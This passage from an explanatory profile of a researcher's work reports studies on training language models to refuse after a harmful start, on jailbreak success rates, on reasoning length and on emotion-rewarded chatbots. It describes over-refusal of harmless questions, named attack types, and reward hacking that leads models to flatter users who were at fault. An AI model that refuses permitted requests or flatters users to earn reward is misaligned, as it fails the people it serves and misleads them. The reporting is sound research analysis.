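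Both teams responded by training models to recover from a bad start. In the method of Yuan and colleagues, each training example contains a harmful question $q$, a safe answer $r$ and a harmful answer $h$. Training minimises the average of

$$-\log P(r \mid q, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log P(\text{sorry} \mid q, h_{<t})$$

The first term gives the model the opening of the harmful answer, cut off at a random point $k$, and trains it to continue with the safe answer. The second trains it to produce the word "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer. If that answer is 100 tokens long, the first term trains the model to switch from harm to refusal once, and the second does so 100 times. Neither term rewards the model for producing the harmful text.

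The team trained two sizes of Meta's LLaMA3 and two of Mistral's models on 3,000 harmful questions and 60,000 ordinary examples meant to keep the models useful. They then judged by hand how often six kinds of attack succeeded. The table shows results for the larger models. Usefulness is the average score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

| Model | Attacks succeeding, before (%) | After (%) | Usefulness, before | After |
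|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8×7B | 77.1 | 12.6 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 70.6 | 8.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 34.9 | 2.2 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

For the first two models, "before" means ordinary safety training on the same base model. For the third, it means Meta's official release. The averages come from the paper's results for each attack and test. For Mistral, they differ from the 79.1% and 8.7% in the paper's text.

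The second term accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. On LLaMA3-70B, the first term alone reduced the success rate of four attacks that need no access to the model's internals from 63.6% to 55.8%. The second alone reduced it to 17.6%, and the two together to 11.8%. The first term was particularly weak against requests disguised as a programming task, where the harm emerges only as the model completes the code.

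The first term is close to the remedy of Qi and colleagues, who trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse 256 harmful questions, half the time after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When they then supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1% without the training. Its score on a general usefulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Yuan and colleagues tried this remedy on LLaMA3-70B against an attack that makes the model continue a text instead of answering a user. The attack succeeded 25.0% of the time, compared with 4.0% under their own method. Yuan and colleagues were comparing their own method with a competing one, but their separate tests of the two terms support the result.

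A refusal is little use if it comes after the dangerous instructions. Yuan and colleagues checked for this and found that their model almost always stopped before giving any harmful steps. They also tested it on 200 crime-related XSafety prompts in each of five languages (English, French, Spanish, German and Chinese). It remained safe in all of them, although its safety examples were only in English. The test did not cover the languages with the least training text.

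The main drawback was excessive refusal. After ordinary safety training, LLaMA3-70B wrongly refused 18.8% of harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. With the new method, it refused 64.0%. Adding 200 harmless questions of this kind to the training reduced refusals to 18.0%, but the success rate of attacks rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The 13.2% rate is the fairer measure of the method, since few people would want a model that refuses most of these harmless questions. The improvement in refusals may be partly specific to the test, because the added questions came from the same dataset.

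The experiments used single questions rather than conversations and covered only six attacks. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could adapt to the method. Qi and colleagues found that retraining their improved model on harmful examples could still undo much of its safety.

Later work has extended safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents training examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, this training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, by the paper's measure. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. As the model continues to write harmful text, its internal response to the marker shows more and more clearly that the text is harmful. As in the 2026 finding about low-resource languages, the model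 detects the harm, but its training has not reliably connected that information to a refusal.

### Tu's share and his public statements

Tu's individual contribution to this research is hard to establish. He is the last author on the ChatGPT translation study, the second of seven on *All Languages Matter* and, according to dblp, the last of eight on *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*. The last place often goes to a senior researcher who supervised the work, but the three papers list Wenxiang Jiao, Jen-tse Huang and Pinjia He, respectively, as corresponding authors.

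Wenxuan Wang, Youliang Yuan and Huang worked on both *All Languages Matter* and *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* as interns at Tencent AI Lab. Tu may well have guided them, but the papers don't describe who did what. Tu's own list marks him as corresponding author of another 2024 paper led by Wang, about the dominance of English-speaking culture in LLMs, but not of *All Languages Matter* or "GPT-4 is too Smart to be Safe", so the omissions are probably not an oversight.

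Only three of the roughly 130 entries in his list of papers mention safety in their titles: the two papers just mentioned and one on a model that handles video. The list ends in 2024 and omits *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*. Titles are a rough guide, since a paper on whether the hidden marks in machine-written text survive translation also concerns misuse, but most of the list is about translation.

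*All Languages Matter* ends with a call for researchers, developers and policymakers to work together on AI safety across languages. Seven authors made that call jointly, and neither it nor Tu's choice of research topics shows what he himself thinks about the wider risks of AI or how governments should regulate it.

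## How much models reason, and how they deal with people

Since late 2024 Tu has also studied how much LLMs should reason before they answer, and how well they deal with people. The first question arose with OpenAI's o1 and its imitators, known as reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning first. This helps on hard problems, but every token takes computing time.

Tu co-wrote papers on overthinking, in which a model reasons far more than a problem needs, and underthinking, in which it drops promising lines of reasoning too early. A model that underthinks can still write a very long answer if it keeps changing its approach without following any to the end.

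### Overthinking

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, to add 2 and 3. It reached the answer after 39 tokens, then wrote another 862 in which it solved the problem 12 more times, by counting objects, subtracting, and converting the numbers into binary and Roman numerals. Tu is one of the paper's two corresponding authors.

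The paper's main measure, outcome efficiency, is the share of tokens a model has used when it first reaches the right answer. Here it is 39/901, or 4.3%. For a set of $N$ problems, the measure is the average

$$E = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_N}{N}, \qquad e_i = \frac{f_i}{L_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the length of the whole answer to problem $i$ and $f_i$ is the length up to the first correct solution. If the model never finds the right answer, $e_i$ is 0. A second measure gives credit for variety. The 13 solutions used seven different methods, and the first use of each took 323 tokens in total, or 35.8% of the answer.

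The team applied both measures to QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems, from primary-school arithmetic to school competitions. When the models found the right answer, their first solution was correct more than 92% of the time. Outcome efficiency was between 41.9% and 52.3%. The models also repeated themselves more on easier problems. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels of the competition set and 3.0 on the two hardest.

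Outcome efficiency counts everything after the first correct answer as waste, including checks. But a model can't look up the correct answer, so a check that turns out to be unnecessary may still have been sensible. To make the answers shorter, the team had QwQ answer each training problem ten times, discarded the wrong answers and shortened the rest. They then trained it to prefer a shortened answer to the longest one. The shortening method they chose allowed for checking by keeping everything up to the first correct solution, plus one more solution.

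| Test problems | Accuracy before (%) | After (%) | Tokens before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school arithmetic (ASDIV) | 96.9 | 96.8 | 742 | 382 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 94.8 | 96.0 | 773 | 417 |
| School competitions (MATH500) | 93.0 | 92.8 | 2,408 | 1,331 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 59.6 | 59.1 | 3,228 | 2,086 |
| Advanced competition (AIME 2024) | 46.7 | 43.3 | 9,481 | 5,155 |

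AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the drop there is one problem. On MATH500 these figures give a saving of 45%, although the paper's introduction gives 48.6%. Removing the check as well reduced the MATH500 answers to 1,016 tokens but lowered accuracy to 91.0%, so some of the tokens that seemed wasted were useful.

### Underthinking

A month later, *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) described the other failure. Tu is its sole corresponding author. In the paper's main example, QwQ had to find points that satisfied two equations, each resembling the equation of an ellipse. It first identified the equations as ellipses and set the two expressions equal, which was a sound approach. It abandoned this line of reasoning after 411 tokens, tried 24 others over the next 7,270, and then guessed.

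The answer is more than eight times as long as the one about 2 + 3, but the model did too little work on the idea that mattered. The paper's underthinking score is the share of a wrong answer that comes after the first promising line of reasoning:

$$U = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_M}{M}, \qquad u_i = 1 - \frac{g_i}{L_i}$$

Here $M$ is the number of wrong answers, $L_i$ is again the length of the whole answer, and $g_i$ is the length up to the end of the first promising line. The example scores $1 - 411/7681$, or about 0.95. An answer with no promising line scores 0, because the model failed to understand the problem rather than giving up on a good idea.

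To find the promising lines, the researchers gave two other models the correct answer and asked whether each line could lead to it. By this test, more than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one promising line. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because in a check on 55 lines that had led to wrong answers, the method approved about 18%. If such errors were independent, an answer with ten bad lines would have an 87% chance of having at least one approved by mistake.

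On AIME 2024, wrong answers were also much longer than right ones and changed approach far more often. But a hard problem can cause both the switching and the error, so making a model switch less gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues did this with a penalty inspired by coverage methods from Tu's translation work. During the first 600 tokens of a line of reasoning, they subtracted 3 from the model's internal score for words such as "alternatively". This divides the odds of choosing such a word by about 20 and needs no retraining.

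QwQ's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1% on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, and from 57.6% to 59.1% on GPQA. DeepSeek-R1 gained only one point on AIME, from 73.8% to 74.8%, although its switching words fell from 13.8 to 5.7 per answer. If abandoned good ideas caused most of R1's errors, such a large reduction should have helped more. Much of its switching probably happened because it was already stuck. Telling R1 to finish every idea lowered its accuracy slightly, to 72.4%.

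### Choosing how much to reason

An agent needs more reasoning at some steps of a task than at others. Finding a thermometer in an unfamiliar building takes a plan, but once the agent has opened the bathroom door, it only needs to walk in. In *Think Fast and Slow* (2026), Yang, Ye and colleagues, including Tu as tenth of 13 authors, trained small models to choose among four depths of reasoning at each step. At the shallowest, the agent acts at once. At the second, it reviews its situation and the available actions. At the third, it also reflects on what it has already tried, and at the deepest, it works through the likely consequences of several actions.

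The team first trained the models on roughly equal numbers of examples at each depth. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. For each step of a successful run, they kept the action $a$ but generated new reasoning at all four depths. They measured the model's confidence in the action after the reasoning at depth $k$ by the average log-probability of the action's tokens:

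$$C_k = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{n} \log P(a_n \mid \text{history},\ \text{reasoning}_k,\ a_{<n})$$

Reasoning depths that gave higher confidence received a larger share of the reward. Because the model can be confident and wrong, the team used confidence only on successful runs. When they extended the method to failed runs, the model began acting without reasoning in 83.1% of steps in a household simulation, and its success rate there fell from 92.5% to 83.0%.

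Trained with the new method, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 completed 82.3% of tasks across the household simulation and a school science simulation, using 1,641 tokens per task. A standard reinforcement learning method, from the same starting point, reached 68.3% with 4,367 tokens. OpenAI's o3 completed 64.0%, but it had no training on these tasks, so the comparison with standard training is fairer. The model used the deepest level of reasoning in 76.8% of household steps under standard training and in 12.3% under the new method. Standard training gives every step in a successful run the same credit, and deeper reasoning often accompanies success, so the model learns to reason deeply even where it doesn't need to.

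Models with reasoning turned off avoid overthinking but do much worse on hard problems. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tests for both overthinking and underthinking. It measures underthinking by accuracy on problems that call for reasoning, rather than by the ideas a model abandons. Without its reasoning mode, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97.4% on the overthinking questions and 32.1% on the underthinking ones. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) extends the study of overthinking to simple questions outside mathematics and science.

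Both failures are well documented in models from 2024 and 2025, and Yang and colleagues show that a standard training method can still produce overthinking. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how far either failure persists in them.

### Scoring a conversation by how the user feels

Tu's other recent research concerns conversation. His team develops companion agents, which he describes as "personalized, proactive, and productive AI partners". These agents have to respond well to feelings as well as to questions.

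He had worked on emotion before joining that team. He was seventh of eight authors on *Apathetic or Empathetic?*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper that compared models' emotional responses with people's. Its earlier version, *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?* (2023), used 428 situations that might provoke negative emotions such as anger or fear, and 1,266 human responses. The five models from OpenAI and Meta generally responded appropriately, but none closely matched people. Newer models do better on at least some related tasks. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of words and images often correlated with human ratings at 0.9 or more, although the models' ratings varied less than people's.

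In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, Zhang and colleagues tested how well chatbots help someone with their emotions, rather than just recognise them. The language model DeepSeek-V3 plays simulated users, each with a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation, a hidden wish and an emotion score from 0 to 100. After every reply from the chatbot, DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how the user would feel, updates the score and writes the user's next message. The chatbot's result is the score at the end.

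In one conversation, a user with a score of 40 said they had been going to many events but felt something was missing. A short, sympathetic reply from GPT-4o raised the score to 50. A longer one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the feeling to a gap in an AI's knowledge, lowered it to 30.

A March 2025 version of GPT-4o came first, averaging 79.9 across 100 conversations, while the August 2024 version scored 31.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro came fourth with 62.9, though it was then top of Arena, a ranking based on people's votes.

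The paper reports strong correlations (about 0.8) between these scores and two other measures of empathy. But DeepSeek-V3 produced those measures too, so they mainly show that its judgements are consistent. A check with four human annotators is better evidence. They judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall at 100 points in the conversations, and the simulator agreed with the majority 90% of the time. But the annotators were imagining someone else's feelings, and they judged only the direction of the change.

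In *RLVER*, Wang and colleagues turned the test into a training method, using the final emotion score, divided by 100, as the reward in reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-7B. The model's score on the test rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the best commercial models, and the share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Its mathematics score fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6. The version that scored 79.2 wrote out its reasoning before each reply, and a model trained the same way without that step scored 61.7.

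DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from learning to suit this particular simulator. In everyday chat, the trained model improved less, from 37.8 to 62.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3. Training with a stricter simulated user did not produce a better model. The resulting model scored 66.4 on the standard test, and it also did worse than the ordinarily trained model on a test with strict users.

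### The risk of flattery

A chatbot rewarded for making users feel better may learn to flatter them. Some features of the test encourage this. In 24 of the 100 conversations, the user secretly wants sincere praise for something they did or wants to hear that they were not at fault. Praise for a real achievement isn't necessarily flattery, but a user who wants to hear that they did nothing wrong may have been at fault. *RLVER* instructed the model during training to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer, and did not mention honesty in those instructions. Praise became much more common during training, while advice remained rare.

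The choice of simulator also affects the scores. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user, the average score rose from 46.5 to 64.8, and they found that GPT-4o rewarded empty reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!" DeepSeek-V3 was stricter about generic comfort. As part of their argument that their model had not learned to exploit the reward, Wang and colleagues noted that its replies did not simply become longer. This is evidence against padding, but it doesn't rule out flattery, since a flattering reply can be short.

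Other research suggests that the risk is real. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains how models trained on human preferences learn that agreeing with users earns high rewards. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained on warmer answers flattered users more, even though the instructions for making those answers warmer said to leave the facts unchanged. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) notes that GPT-4o endorsed users' implausible claims after an April 2025 update. The version that topped Tu's ranking was from March, so the episode does not show that the test rewarded this fault.

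The most direct evidence comes from *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), a controlled experiment with empathetic training that rewards user satisfaction. The trained models could still tell which users were at fault, but they became more likely to endorse both those who were and those who weren't. The experiment did not test Tu's own model, but it used the same kind of reward. A companion agent would face this problem for much longer than the ten turns *RLVER* allows, and a user's mood at the end of one conversation is a poor guide to whether the advice was good for them.

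### Playing villains

Companion agents may also need to play characters who are not kind. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well 18 versions of leading models could do this. Tu is again one of two corresponding authors. The test has 800 characters from fiction, divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. The researchers told each model that it was an expert actor and gave it a character profile and a scene to continue. Language models then marked each departure from the character on a scale of severity from 1 to 5, and the score was

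$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of these marks, $D_m$ is the worst single mark, and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks, which offsets the greater chance of error in a longer scene.

The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Models often replaced scheming with open aggression. In a scene between two calculating rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match, while GLM-4.6, which scored highest on villains, wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations. Reasoning before the reply did not help. In seven models that could reply with or without reasoning, it changed the average villain score from 2.59 to 2.57.

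Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. That would explain why characters' negative traits drew larger penalties than positive ones, 3.41 against 3.16 on average, and why Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, ranked between 10th and 16th on villains.

Other results fit the safety-training explanation less well. The two lowest-ranked models were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, not Claude. Among villains, loyalty drew a larger penalty than cruelty (3.74 against 3.33), although there is no obvious reason why safety training would suppress loyalty. Scores fell most between flawed but good characters and egoists, not between egoists and villains. General training to be helpful could explain that fall, as could a shortage of examples, since only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection were villains. Separating these causes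 would require testing the same model before and after safety training, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama-2-7B, but the villain study compares only finished models.
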